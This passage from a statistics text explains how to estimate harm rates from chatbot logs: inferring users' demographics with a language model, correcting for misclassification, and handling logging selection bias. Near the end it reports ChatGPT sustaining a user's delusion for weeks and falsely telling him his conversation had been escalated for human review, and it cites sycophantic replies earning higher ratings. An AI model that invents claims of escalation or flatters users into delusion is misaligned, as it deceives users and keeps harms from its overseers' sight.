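The Decoder, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, reported that this system misclassifies roughly 12% of minors as adults and that about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week. That would be 12 million misclassified minors. An analyst would also need to know how often the system mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes this error but gives no rate. If the system made it for 2% of 750 million adults, the cell for minors would contain 15 million adults and 88 million actual minors.

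Teenagers labelled as adults will probably also stay mislabelled for longer than adults labelled as teenagers. Adults who lose access to features can prove their age with a selfie, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, but a teenager labelled as an adult has little reason to complain. ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence and romantic role play for accounts it treats as under 18. A mislabelled teenager may therefore receive harmful outputs that a correctly labelled one would not, so errors in the label are related to harm.

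### A language model reading the messages

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how much a language model can infer about people from what they write to ChatGPT. They used complete chat histories from 1,057 paid donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, whose age, gender and country they already knew. The donors came from the same project as those in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study of health advice.

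The procedure had four steps.

1. Discard the chatbot's replies and keep only the user's messages.
2. Use Llama-3.3-70B, a model that anyone can download and run, to find and remove messages in which users state their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity.
3. Give the same model the first 5% of a user's remaining messages. Ask for a short explanation, followed by an age bracket, a gender or a country.
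4. Repeat with the first 10%, then 15%, and so on up to the full history.

Zaman and Garimella report the results as *F1 scores*, which combine precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Recall for women, for example, is the share of women labelled as women, and precision is the share of people labelled as women who are women. The *weighted* F1 averages the F1 scores of all groups, weighted by group size. With full histories, the language model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the largest group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. A simpler classifier trained on word counts and writing style scored 0.52, 0.64 and 0.48, so the language model was far better at inferring country but barely better at inferring age.

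The results by group are much less even.

| Group | People | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 360 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Men | 697 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Brazil | 205 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| India | 456 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Nigeria | 206 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Pakistan | 190 | 0.53 | 0.98 |

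In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), the model recognised none of the 59 donors aged 45 or over as being that old. With such a small group, this result is compatible with a true recall of up to about 6%. The study provides even less evidence about people of retirement age, because only nine of these donors were 55 or older.

An analyst estimating a harm rate could probably infer users' attributes more accurately than Zaman and Garimella did. They were studying what can still be inferred from a redacted log, so they deleted the most useful evidence. About one message in 200 in the original histories revealed the user's age, and an analyst has no statistical reason to discard those messages.

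### Four stereotypes

Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring assumptions. The model took questions about programming, Linux or finance as a sign that the user was a man. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It also took technical skill as a sign of living in the West, and fluent English without local words or currency as a sign of being American. It associated modern software and informal writing with youth, so it placed people over 45 who discussed 3D modelling in younger age brackets.

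A model's explanation may not be the real cause of its answer, but the errors mostly fit these four patterns. The model placed 113 people in the United States or Britain, although none of the donors lived there. Zaman and Garimella overstate this error when they say that the model took about a quarter of Nigerians and half of Pakistanis for Americans or Britons. It misplaced about 140 people from those two countries, so it must have placed some of them elsewhere. The precision for India implies that the model also wrongly labelled about 60 people as Indian.

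The assumption about technical subjects seems especially poor for these countries. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between the subjects men and women asked about after correcting for the number of comparisons. Among ChatGPT's users worldwide, those with masculine names ask for technical help more often, according to Quartz's report on Chatterji and colleagues' study. A rule that works slightly better than chance worldwide can therefore fail in the countries whose users an analyst is trying to classify.

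### How much history each attribute needs

Zaman and Garimella also recorded how much of each person's message history the model had to read before its answer was correct and stayed correct. The median was 5% of messages for country and gender, the smallest amount they tested, and 70% for age. For gender, the median was 20% among women and 5% among men. These figures exclude people for whom the model never settled on the correct answer.

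Accuracy across everyone is more informative for an analyst with short histories.

| Share of history | Country | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59% | 73% | 43% |
| 25% | 75% | 75% | 49% |
| 100% | 81% | 76% | 52% |

The median donor sent 427 messages, so even 5% of that history is about 21 messages, more than many users in public logs have sent. More text sometimes made the guesses worse. The model recognised 94% of Brazilians from a quarter of their history but only 81% from all of it.

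### What newer models would change

Llama 3.3 came out in December 2024, and much stronger models now exist. Zaman and Garimella's comparison suggests that more capable models infer attributes more accurately. On 100 test cases per attribute, accuracy for gender rose from 62% with an 8-billion-parameter model to 71% with a 32-billion-parameter model and 76% with Llama-3.3-70B. Accuracy for age rose from 38% to 46% and 51% across the same three models. Each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, and the models came from three companies, so size isn't the only difference between them.

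A stronger model should be able to use more clues, such as the name of a school examination or a reference to a childhood television programme, and it might rely less on stereotypes. But it can't recover information that the messages don't contain. If a 50-year-old and a 25-year-old ask the same questions about the same software in the same style, no model can reliably tell them apart. Zaman and Garimella point out that some models may refuse to guess, which would create another group of users whose attributes are unknown.

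Asking for a single label can also bias the estimated size of each group, even when the model is highly capable. Suppose 30% of the people who write in a certain way are over 45. A model that knows this but must choose the more likely age group will label everyone who writes that way as younger. If it gives probabilities instead, the analyst can add them up and count 30% of these people as over 45. Zaman and Garimella's prompts required a single label, so their result of zero for the oldest users doesn't prove that the histories contained no evidence of age.

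### Joining inference to population counts

Researchers tried to combine inferred attributes with population figures before chatbots became popular. In *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data*, Wang, Hale and colleagues (2019) built M3, a system for Twitter accounts in 32 languages that predicts gender, one of four age brackets, and whether an account belongs to an organisation.

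M3 uses the username, display name, biography and profile picture, and ignores what the person posts. Many users appear only once in a sample of tweets, so their posts would provide little text. Ignoring posts also keeps the inference separate from the language researchers want to study. This separation matters just as much for chatbots, because if a model guesses a user's age from the same conversation that an annotator checks for harm, the subject of the conversation can affect both labels.

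To train M3, Wang, Hale and colleagues began with about 4 million profiles whose biographies revealed gender, such as "mother of two wonderful kids". They hid the word that gave gender away so that the network had to learn from other clues. They then used its confident predictions from pictures to label more profiles, including in languages with few examples. Even people found age hard to judge, with annotators' agreement at 0.57 for age and 0.81 for gender, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

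The second stage estimates each group's *inclusion probability*, the chance that one of its members is on Twitter. Suppose M3 finds 500 women in their twenties in a region where the census counts 10,000, which gives an inclusion probability of 5%. If it finds 300 in a similar region, the estimated number of women in their twenties living there is 300/0.05 = 6,000. Wang, Hale and colleagues used multilevel regression to estimate these probabilities from many regions at once. The method corrects for differences in how readily people of each age and gender join Twitter. It can also correct for some of M3's mistakes if they are equally common in both regions.

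The researchers tested the method by comparing its population estimates with official counts for regions across Europe. Adjusting for inferred age and gender reduced the error significantly compared with a model that ignored these attributes. This suggests that inferred demographics can improve population counts, but a harm rate also depends on how often the people in each cell received harmful outputs. M3 is of little use for chatbot logs because they contain no public biographies or profile pictures.

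### Why overall accuracy is the wrong measure

In the example service's log, 90,000 of the 100,000 users are under 35. A program that labelled everyone as under 35 would be 90% accurate, but it would leave the older cell empty, so that cell's weight would be 0.4/0, which is undefined. A program that labelled 80% of each age group correctly would be less accurate overall but far more useful. It would label 26,000 people as older, including 8,000 of the 10,000 who are. The other 18,000 would be under 35, so the analyst would have to correct for the labelling errors before trusting the cell's harm rate.

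The same thing would happen with Zaman and Garimella's labels. OpenAI publishes shares of messages for people aged 45–54, 55–64 and 65 or over, but an analyst using the labels would have nobody to put in those three cells. The 59 donors in these age groups would be counted in younger cells and given younger users' weights. Merging everyone over 35 into one cell would let the analyst weight that cell, but it would contain few of the oldest users if the model took most of them for people in their twenties.

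Overall scores also depend on the mix of people tested. When Zaman and Garimella repeated the gender test on 212 of the Indian donors, the weighted F1 rose from 0.76 to 0.88, but recall for women rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. Much of the apparent improvement came from the larger share of men, who were 82% of this group and 66% of the full group.

Even when the number of people assigned to each cell is right, many of them may be in the wrong cell. The model labelled about 180 donors as 35–44, close to the true number of 185, but only 65 of them were that age.

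Reweighting can also distort the mix of users within a group. Suppose an analyst uses the inferred genders to weight the 1,057 donors to a user base that is half women. Women would actually make up 49% of the weighted sample, close to the target, but each woman the model classified correctly would count 3.3 times as much as each woman it classified as a man. If the stereotypes explain the errors, women who ask about programming would count for too little and other women for too much. The estimated harm rate for women would then be wrong whenever these two groups of women receive harmful outputs at different rates.

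Analysts should judge an inference method by its recall and precision in each cell, measured on people like those in the log, because the average across cells can be high even if one cell is empty.

### The privacy objection

Someone who shares a chat history for research may not expect the researchers to guess their gender or religion from it. Zaman and Garimella argue that inference harms people by exposing those who fit the model's assumptions and misrepresenting those who don't. Their results show that removing names doesn't prevent this. They add that data-protection law gives people rights over data collected about them but much less protection against inferences. For the 212 Indian donors, the model also predicted religion from ChatGPT histories with a weighted F1 of 0.71, and voting preference with 0.52. If a file of such guesses leaked, it could endanger people, including those it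 was wrong about.

The simplest alternative to inferring users' attributes is to ask them. Zaman and Garimella's donors filled in a survey, so estimating a harm rate from their logs would not require inferring age or gender. Self-report is less practical for logs that already exist or whose users can't be contacted. People can also lie or decline to answer, and leaving out those who decline biases the shares in the same way as leaving out unknown names.

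Providers can also withhold individual guesses from researchers. Post-stratification requires only the number of logged users in each cell and the number who received a harmful output, so a provider could run the inference internally and release those totals. OpenAI does something similar for Signals, adding random noise to the totals so that nobody can learn much about any single message. The guarantee applies to one message at a time, so it is weaker for a person who sent hundreds. This approach also doesn't satisfy someone who objects to a company guessing their gender at all.

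Explicit consent answers that objection better. Zaman and Garimella's donors agreed to research on what AI systems can infer about them, and the researchers analysed the histories with a model they could run themselves. They still chose not to predict caste, which the Indian donors had reported, because they feared legitimising automated caste profiling. But an analyst who relies on consent again has a sample of volunteers.

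An analyst can also reduce the risk by inferring fewer attributes. Where gender is barely related to harm, as in most of the countries that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied, inferring it intrudes on users' privacy and does little to improve the estimate. Before inferring anyone's gender, analysts can check how strongly it is related to harm in a small group of consenting donors who have stated theirs.

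## Correcting the estimate for errors in inferred attributes

When an analyst weights by guessed ages, every cell contains some people who belong in another. Suppose a model guesses the ages of the example service's logged users and is right for half of the older users and 90% of the younger ones. Suppose it is also equally accurate for harmed and unharmed users of the same age.

| | Labelled under 35 | Labelled 35 or over |
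|---|---|---|
| Truly under 35 | 81,000 | 9,000 |
| Truly 35 or over | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Users with a harmful output | 202 | 58 |
| Harm rate | 0.23% | 0.41% |

The true rates are 0.2% and 0.8%, so the errors have made the cells' rates closer together than the true rates. Each cell's rate is an average of the true groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the cell. Only 36% of the users labelled as older really are older, so that cell's rate is 0.36 × 0.8% + 0.64 × 0.2% ≈ 0.41%.

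Reweighting these cells to the true population shares gives 0.6 × 0.235% + 0.4 × 0.414% = 0.31%. This closes only about a quarter of the gap between the raw rate of 0.26% and the true rate of 0.44%, because many users are mislabelled and get the wrong weight. Everyone labelled as older gets a weight of 0.4/0.14 = 2.9, including 9,000 younger users, while half of the older users get a weight of only 0.7. Older users make up 18% of the weighted sample but 40% of the service's users.

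The same mixing hides differences between groups. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) shows that auditors who ignore errors in inferred attributes underestimate how unevenly a platform delivers adverts to two groups, and can miss a real imbalance.

### Using the same labels for the population

The errors would not cancel if the provider also ran the age model on all 10 million users and took the population shares from its labels. The model would label 2.6 million users as older (half of the 4 million who are, and a tenth of the 6 million who aren't). The estimate would be 0.74 × 0.235% + 0.26 × 0.414% = 0.28%, which is worse than the 0.31% calculated with the true shares.

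Errors in the age labels make the log look more like the population than it is. Older users make up 10% of the log and 40% of the population, but the labels put them at 14% and 26%, so reweighting corrects a much smaller imbalance. The users labelled as older also differ between the two. Only 36% of them are actually older in the log, compared with 77% in the population, so their harm rate is 0.41% in the log and 0.66% in the population. Selection is therefore not ignorable within the labelled age groups, even though it is within the true ones.

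Survey statisticians post-stratify by inferred categories, and Breidt and Opsomer (2008) prove in *Endogenous Post-Stratification in Surveys* that this can work. Their main example is the US Forest Service's survey of forest plots, where a model classifies every point on a satellite map and the analyst reweights the plots to match the map's category proportions. The estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows, even though the model misclassifies some plots. But the surveyors chose the plots with known probabilities, so each labelled category can have the same true composition in the sample as on the map. Reweighting only has to make an unbiased estimate more precise, whereas with a chat log it has to remove a bias, and labelling errors leave part of that bias in place.

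### Undoing the mixture

An analyst who knows how often the model mistakes one group for another can work backwards from the inferred groups to the true ones. The *misclassification matrix* lists these rates, with one row for each true group.

| True group | Labelled under 35 | Labelled 35 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 35 or over | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Let $a$ be the share of older users labelled as older (0.5) and $b$ the share of younger users labelled as older (0.1). If $O$ of the $N$ logged users are older, the model labels $aO + b(N - O)$ users as older. Solving for $O$ gives

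$$O = \frac{\text{number labelled older} - bN}{a - b} = \frac{14{,}000 - 10{,}000}{0.4} = 10{,}000$$

The model labels 58 of the 260 harmed users as older, and the same formula gives an estimated (58 − 26)/0.4 = 80 who actually are. The harm rate is therefore 80/10,000 = 0.8% for older users and 180/90,000 = 0.2% for younger ones, and reweighting these rates gives 0.44%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction for an imperfect judge, applied once to all users and once to the harmed ones.

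With more than two groups, the analyst solves all the equations together. If $M$ is the matrix and $\mathbf{n}$ is a list of the number of users in each group, then

$$\mathbf{n}_{\text{labelled}} = M^{\top}\,\mathbf{n}_{\text{true}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbf{n}_{\text{true}} = (M^{\top})^{-1}\,\mathbf{n}_{\text{labelled}}$$

The calculation needs only the totals in each cell, so an outsider could apply it to counts that a provider releases. Imana and colleagues designed their own correction for a similar case, in which auditors see only an advertising platform's totals.

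A misclassification matrix has no inverse if the model never uses one of the labels. If there are four age groups and the model labels nobody as 45 or over, the analyst has to work out the true sizes of four groups from only three counts. Zaman and Garimella's model comes close to this, since it recognised none of the donors aged 45 or over. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories, or assuming that the model only confuses neighbouring categories when they are ordered, as age groups are.

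Large matrices are also hard to estimate, because ten countries would require 90 separate error rates. *VA-Calibration* (2026), which corrects computer-assigned causes of death, uses a simpler model that needs only 19 numbers for ten categories. Each true cause has its own chance of correct identification, and when the algorithm is wrong, each label has a fixed "pull", or tendency to be chosen, regardless of the true cause. This could suit guesses of country, since Zaman and Garimella's model chose the United States in 98 of the 124 cases where it named a country outside the four it was tested on.

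The matrix should come from a validation set, a random sample of logged users whose true ages the analyst can establish. Error rates from another source can distort the estimate more than the age-inference errors they are meant to correct. If an analyst borrowed a $b$ of 12% when the true value was 10%, the corrected rate would be 0.66%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes the related point that a larger validation set narrows the interval but still relies on the assumption that its errors match those in the data of interest.

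Analysts also have to draw the validation set the same way as the sample it corrects, as Dobi and colleagues do for their judge. Picking validation users by drawing random messages would select mostly heavy users, whose ages may be easier to guess.

### When the error depends on harm

The correction used the same value of $a$ for harmed users as for everyone else. If the model recognises harmed older users more or less often than unharmed ones, the error is *differential*, and the correction can be badly wrong. In every column below, the true rate is 0.44% and the model still recognises 50% of unharmed older users.

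| Harmed older users labelled correctly | 30% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reweighting | 0.27% | 0.31% | 0.36% |
| Correction that assumes 50% | 0.31% | 0.44% | 0.64% |

In the last column, the model labels 82 harmed users as older, of whom 64 are and 18 aren't. The correction subtracts 26 for expected mistakes and divides the remaining 56 by 0.4, which gives 140 harmed older users when there are actually 80. Plain reweighting is off by 0.08 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is off by 0.20.

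Differential error is likely when the same text reveals both the user's age and the harm. For example, a question about whether to double a dose of arthritis medicine hints at the user's age and could also elicit dangerous advice. The older users in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study had disclosed more illnesses and medicines, which raised their measured risk and could also reveal their age. The topic of a harmful conversation could also make the inferred age less accurate. A model that associates cryptocurrency with youth may classify a 60-year-old who receives reckless advice about it as 25.

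Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, measured an error of this kind in 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts. To estimate the pay difference between remote and office jobs, Farahat used a language model to label each job as remote or not. The model labelled almost no office jobs as remote, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs. It tended to find remote jobs when a short advert mentioned remote work at the top, and to miss them when a long advert mentioned it once. Because long adverts are usually for better-paid jobs, the remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than comparable ones it found.

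The estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too small. About two-thirds of that bias came from which remote jobs the model missed, and the rest from how many it missed. People often check such a model by reading the adverts it labelled as remote and counting the mistakes, which would have made this one look very accurate. The length of chat histories could cause a similar problem, since users who write more reveal more about themselves and have more chances to receive a harmful output.

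An analyst can reduce the problem by guessing ages only from messages sent before the study week, but some of it may remain because people return to the same subjects. Checking the harmed users' true ages is safer. The example service's log contains only 260 harmed users, and an analyst who knew all their true ages would need the matrix only for the unharmed users. In the case where the model correctly labels 80% of the older harmed users, the check would find 18 younger users among the 82 labelled as older and 16 older users among the 178 labelled as younger, so the corrected count of older harmed users would be 82 − 18 + 16 = 80.

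Farahat's own correction is similar. It starts with the model's labels and adds the average difference between label and truth in an audited sample, so it stays valid when errors depend on the outcome. The audit has to include both jobs the model labelled as remote and jobs it did not, and the auditors should not see the outcome. When a person labelled the adverts with salaries visible, the relationship between their labels and pay was about three times as steep as when salaries were hidden, although Farahat calls this evidence suggestive. Similarly, anyone checking a chatbot user's age should not know whether the user was harmed.

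Research on clinical trials is more reassuring about such errors, but its findings don't carry over to chat logs. Thomas (2023), in *A note on stratification errors in the analysis of clinical trials*, finds that putting patients in the wrong stratum need not bias the estimated effect of a treatment, even when the errors are related to how patients fare. But trials assign treatments at random, and Thomas assumes that staff later correct the recorded strata. A chat log with guessed ages has neither random assignment nor later corrections.

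### A case where reweighting makes the estimate worse

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's Nigerian data can illustrate how labelling errors might affect an estimate. The high-risk rates were 27.7% for women, 10.0% for men and 20.6% overall, so about 60% of the health conversations came from women (0.6 × 27.7% + 0.4 × 10.0% = 20.6%).

As an illustration, suppose the target population has equal numbers of conversations from women and men, so the true rate is 18.9%. Suppose also that the analyst has to infer gender, with the recall that Zaman and Garimella measured (0.50 for women and 0.89 for men). Those figures describe users from four countries, so recall among Nigerians alone could differ. In 1,000 conversations, the labels would be as follows.

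| | Labelled women | Labelled men |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations from women | 300 | 300 |
| Conversations from men | 44 | 356 |
| High-risk share | 25.4% | 18.1% |

Giving the two labels equal weight produces an estimate of 21.8%, which is 2.9 percentage points too high. The raw rate of 20.6% was 1.8 points too high, so reweighting increased the error.

Women account for 60% of the conversations in this sample and are over-represented, so reweighting should reduce their influence. But the model labels only 34% of the conversations as women's. Women therefore appear under-represented, and the analyst gives the conversations labeled as theirs extra weight. This raises women's true share of the weighted sample to 66%.

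Giorgi and colleagues' Twitter study may contain a real example of such a reversal. The typical inferred income was about $36,000, below the census figure of $48,000, but a national survey suggests that Twitter users earn more than the public, at about $59,000. If the survey is right about the users in the study's sample, weighting by inferred income gave extra weight to high earners, who were already overrepresented. Stretching the inferred incomes to match the survey helped, but the predictions were still slightly worse than with no weighting. That adjustment puts the right number of people in each income group but doesn't correct errors in how the model ranked them.

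In the Nigerian case, the matrix correction would recover 18.9% if the model's errors were unrelated to risk, but there is reason to doubt that they are. Women asked about the health of a child or other dependant in 11% of their health conversations, and men in 1% of theirs. Such questions probably make it easier to recognise the writer as a woman, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella list a vulnerable subject, such as an infant, among the things that can make advice unsafe.

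Suppose the model recognised women in 65% of their high-risk conversations, while its overall recall for women stayed at 50%. The correction would estimate a high-risk rate of 38% for women and −6% for men, and an average of 16.2%. A negative rate is impossible, so the analyst would know the estimate was wrong. But if recall in the high-risk conversations were 55%, both estimated rates would be possible, and the analyst would have no sign of the error.

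### Hard labels and probabilities

So far the model has assigned each person to one group. It could instead give a probability for each group, so that someone with a 70% chance of being a woman counts as 0.7 of a woman and 0.3 of a man. Researchers have compared the two approaches most closely for race in the United States, where lenders can't require applicants for credit cards or car loans to state their race. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), calculates the probability of each race from a person's surname and address. A regulator used it to support a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, and later studies suggested that the method overstated racial gaps.

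Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, show how this can happen with two invented neighbourhoods of 100 loan applicants each. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. With hard labels, everyone in the rich neighbourhood counts as A and everyone in the poor one as B. In the first case below, the lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. In the second, the lender still approves more applicants in the rich neighbourhood, but within each neighbourhood its approval rate is 10 percentage points higher for group B than for group A.

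| Approval rate of A minus that of B | Truth | Hard labels | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends only on neighbourhood | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Also favours B within neighbourhoods | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

Hard labels exaggerate the gap in this lending example, whereas they shrank it in the example service. The neighbourhood used to guess someone's race also affects whether they get a loan, so people whose race is guessed wrongly have unusual outcomes for their group. An age model that relies on the subject of a conversation could exaggerate differences between age groups in the same way, if the subject also determines the risk of a harmful output.

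Probabilities are exactly right in the first case because race makes no difference once the neighbourhood is known. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a large sample, the error in a group's estimated rate is

$$-\,\frac{\text{average covariance of membership and outcome among people with the same clues}}{\text{the group's share of the population}}$$

They then used neighbourhood to guess the race of about 17 million American mortgage applicants whose true race was on record. Hard labels overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones, while probabilities understated them. The results of hard labelling also depended heavily on the probability threshold for assigning a label. A threshold of 0.9 left 63% of applicants unlabelled, compared with 6.5% at a threshold of 0.5.

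At the example service, using probabilities would give a worse estimate than using hard labels. If the analyst replaced the "older" and "younger" labels with the correct probabilities of being older, 36% and 6%, the probabilities would add up to the right number of older users. But the estimated harm rate would be 0.32% for older users and 0.25% for younger ones, and reweighting would give 0.28%. Averaging by probability doesn't account for the fact that older users face more harm than younger users with the same label.

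Weighting by probabilities works when harm rates don't vary with age among people who gave the model the same clues. The matrix correction instead works when harm rates don't vary with the clues among people of the same age. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that, unless strong conditions hold, no amount of data with only proxies for group membership is enough to determine the true gap between groups.

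*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) argues that the second condition is usually more believable when the clue is a surname. Race affects many outcomes even among people with the same surname and neighbourhood, whereas surname should seldom matter among people of the same race in the same place. The paper tests this on North Carolina's voter records, which include self-reported race. Black voters registered as Democrats 54.6 percentage points more often than white voters. The most popular method of using BISG gave an estimate of 24.1 points, while the paper's own method gave 48.5 from the same probabilities.

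The example service shows the idea behind their method. In the cell where 5.8% of users are older, the harm rate is 0.235%, and in the cell where 35.7% are older, it is 0.414%. A straight line through these two points gives the true rates of 0.2% where nobody is older and 0.8% where everybody is. When age is inferred from names, each name provides another point on the line.

A first name may be a better clue to gender than the messages when correcting a harm rate, even if it classifies fewer people, because a chatbot's replies depend heavily on what the user writes and, in OpenAI's tests, very little on the user's name. Countries would still have to be treated separately, since both names and harm rates vary between them. Name tables also have gaps. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that US census files omit many surnames common among minorities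 because those surnames are rare overall. For places without such tables, *ℓBISG* (2026) offers a way to estimate probabilities from lists of names typical of each group.

A language model's probabilities also have to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 30% of the people given a 30% chance of being older are in fact older. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) warns that ready-made models for guessing race may not be calibrated. Analysts can check calibration with the same validation set they would use to estimate a matrix.

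### Carrying the matrix's uncertainty into the interval

Error in a misclassification matrix estimated from a small validation set can cause most of the uncertainty in the final rate. Suppose the analyst of the example service learns the true ages of 1,000 randomly chosen logged users, 900 younger and 100 older. The analyst can then estimate the share of older users labelled correctly as 50%, give or take about 10 percentage points, and the share of younger users labelled as older as 10%, give or take 2 points.

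The first share is more uncertain than the second but affects the corrected harm rate less. Varying the first share across its whole range changes the rate only from 0.43% to 0.45%. Varying the second changes it from 0.37% to 0.65%, because the younger users wrongly labelled as older outnumber the older users labelled correctly. Halving the uncertainty in the second share would take about 3,600 younger users with known ages.

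The number of harmed users in the log is uncertain too. Knowing everyone's true age would give an interval of 0.37% to 0.51%. With guessed ages and a perfectly known matrix, it would be about 0.32% to 0.56%, since the correction magnifies chance differences between the cells. Once the matrix is also uncertain, the interval runs from roughly 0.3% to 0.7%. A bootstrap can combine these sources of error:

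1. Draw a new log of the same size from the logged users, with replacement, keeping each user's conversations together.
2. Draw a new validation set in the same way and recalculate the matrix.
3. If the population shares come from a survey, redraw those as well.
4. Apply the correction and the weights, and record the harm rate.
5. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

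In some of the redrawn matrices, the model may do no better than chance, which produces absurd rates. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), which recommends a joint bootstrap for a similar correction in drug discovery, advises against discarding these results because that would make the method look more precise than it is. If the interval is too wide to be useful, the analyst should report that the data are insufficient to estimate the rate.

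The interval allows for chance errors in the matrix but not for differential error. This omission matters more in a larger log, because the interval narrows while the bias remains. Farahat drew 200 resamples of the job adverts, each as large as the full set, and calculated an ordinary 95% interval from the model's uncorrected labels in each. None of the intervals contained the correct value.

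## Testing whether the model's outputs decided what was logged

Weighting by age works only if, among people of the same age, users who received harmful outputs were as likely to enter the log as everyone else. The chatbot's replies can violate this condition. A user may give a flattering reply a thumbs-up, which puts the conversation into a feedback dataset, or may delete a conversation after a frightening reply. Weighting by age can't correct for this, even if every user's age is known.

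### How a reply changes its chance of entering the log

The direction of the effect often depends on whether the user notices the harm. The table gives each route's likely effect on the selection ratio $k$, which is above 1 when harmed users are more likely to be logged than unharmed ones.

| Route | User likes the reply or misses the harm | User notices the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | $k$ above 1 | $k$ below 1 |
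| Thumbs-down | Below 1 | Above 1 |
| Complaint to the provider | Below 1 | Above 1, if the complaint arrives |
| Public link | Above 1 if the reply seems impressive | Above 1 if it is alarming, below 1 if it is embarrassing |
| Longer conversation | Above 1 | Below 1 if the user stops |
| Returning or leaving | Above 1 | Below 1 |
| Deletion | About 1 | Below 1 |

Safety flags don't depend on the user's reaction. They raise $k$ above 1 if a provider keeps flagged conversations for review, and lower it below 1 if researchers remove those conversations before publishing a dataset. Either way, they change $k$ only for the kinds of harm that the filter detects.

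An experiment gives the clearest evidence that replies cause some of these differences. In the live-chat study of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), sycophantic replies made participants more convinced that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it. Yet participants rated the quality of these replies 0.38 scale points higher and their own likelihood of returning 0.51 points higher. Their stated intentions may not match their behavior, but both effects would put more sycophantic conversations into a log of approved replies or returning users.

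If a log includes every conversation with a rated message, long conversations have more chances to enter it. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that in Meta's public test of its chatbot BlenderBot 3, users rated 4.8% of the chatbot's messages, but 19% of conversations contained at least one rating. This matters particularly for delusions, because they may build up over a conversation. Sharma and colleagues grouped Claude conversations with a potential for reality distortion and found that in most groups the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Such conversations would be over-represented in a log of rated conversations even if users rated harmful and harmless messages equally often.

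Thumbs-down ratings may also have little to do with harm. BlenderBot's users gave a thumbs-down to 2.2% of its messages, mostly for being nonsensical or off topic. They marked only 0.1% of all messages as inappropriate.

Users who leave can be missing from a log altogether. Karnam and colleagues accepted only donors with at least 90 days of ChatGPT activity, so anyone who quit after a bad reply in the first week could not take part.

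### A complaint that went nowhere

A chatbot's reply can also prevent a complaint. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced a user named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands, and kept up the delusion for nearly a month. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), an analysis of the transcripts by a former OpenAI safety researcher, reports that Brooks eventually told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation, and a few hours later said the conversation had been marked for human review as a serious incident.

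None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review and can't see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Brooks was sceptical enough to write to OpenAI's support team. The team sent several generic replies, one of which suggested giving bad answers a thumbs-down.

A more trusting user would have accepted ChatGPT's assurance and not complained, so a log of complaints would have missed the case. Adler mentions another distressed user who believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Even Brooks's complaint would mislead someone estimating a weekly rate, because it arrived in one week and the harmful outputs were spread over about four. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent him, so a log built from those flags could include all of those weeks.

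### Why reweighting leaves the error in place

Suppose a cell has $N$ users with a true harm rate of $p$. If unharmed users enter the log with probability $s$, harmed users enter with probability $ks$. The log then contains $kspN$ harmed users and $s(1-p)N$ unharmed ones, so

$$\text{observed rate} = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}$$

Both $s$ and $N$ cancel, so a larger log has the same error. Post-stratification then weights these incorrect rates by the true population shares. The table shows the result for the example service when the analyst knows everyone's true age.

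| | Under 35 | 35 or over | Post-stratified rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1/3$ | 0.07% | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| $k = 1$ (the truth) | 0.20% | 0.80% | 0.44% |
| $k = 3$ | 0.60% | 2.36% | 1.30% |

When harm is rare, the estimate is close to $k$ times the true rate. If $k$ is the same in every cell, neither smaller cells nor a statistical model will remove this bias. The formula multiplies the odds of harm by $k$, so in multilevel regression with post-stratification it only adds $\log k$ to the intercept. The model fits the logged data and estimates the effects of age, country and plan as well as it would without the bias, but every rate it predicts is wrong.

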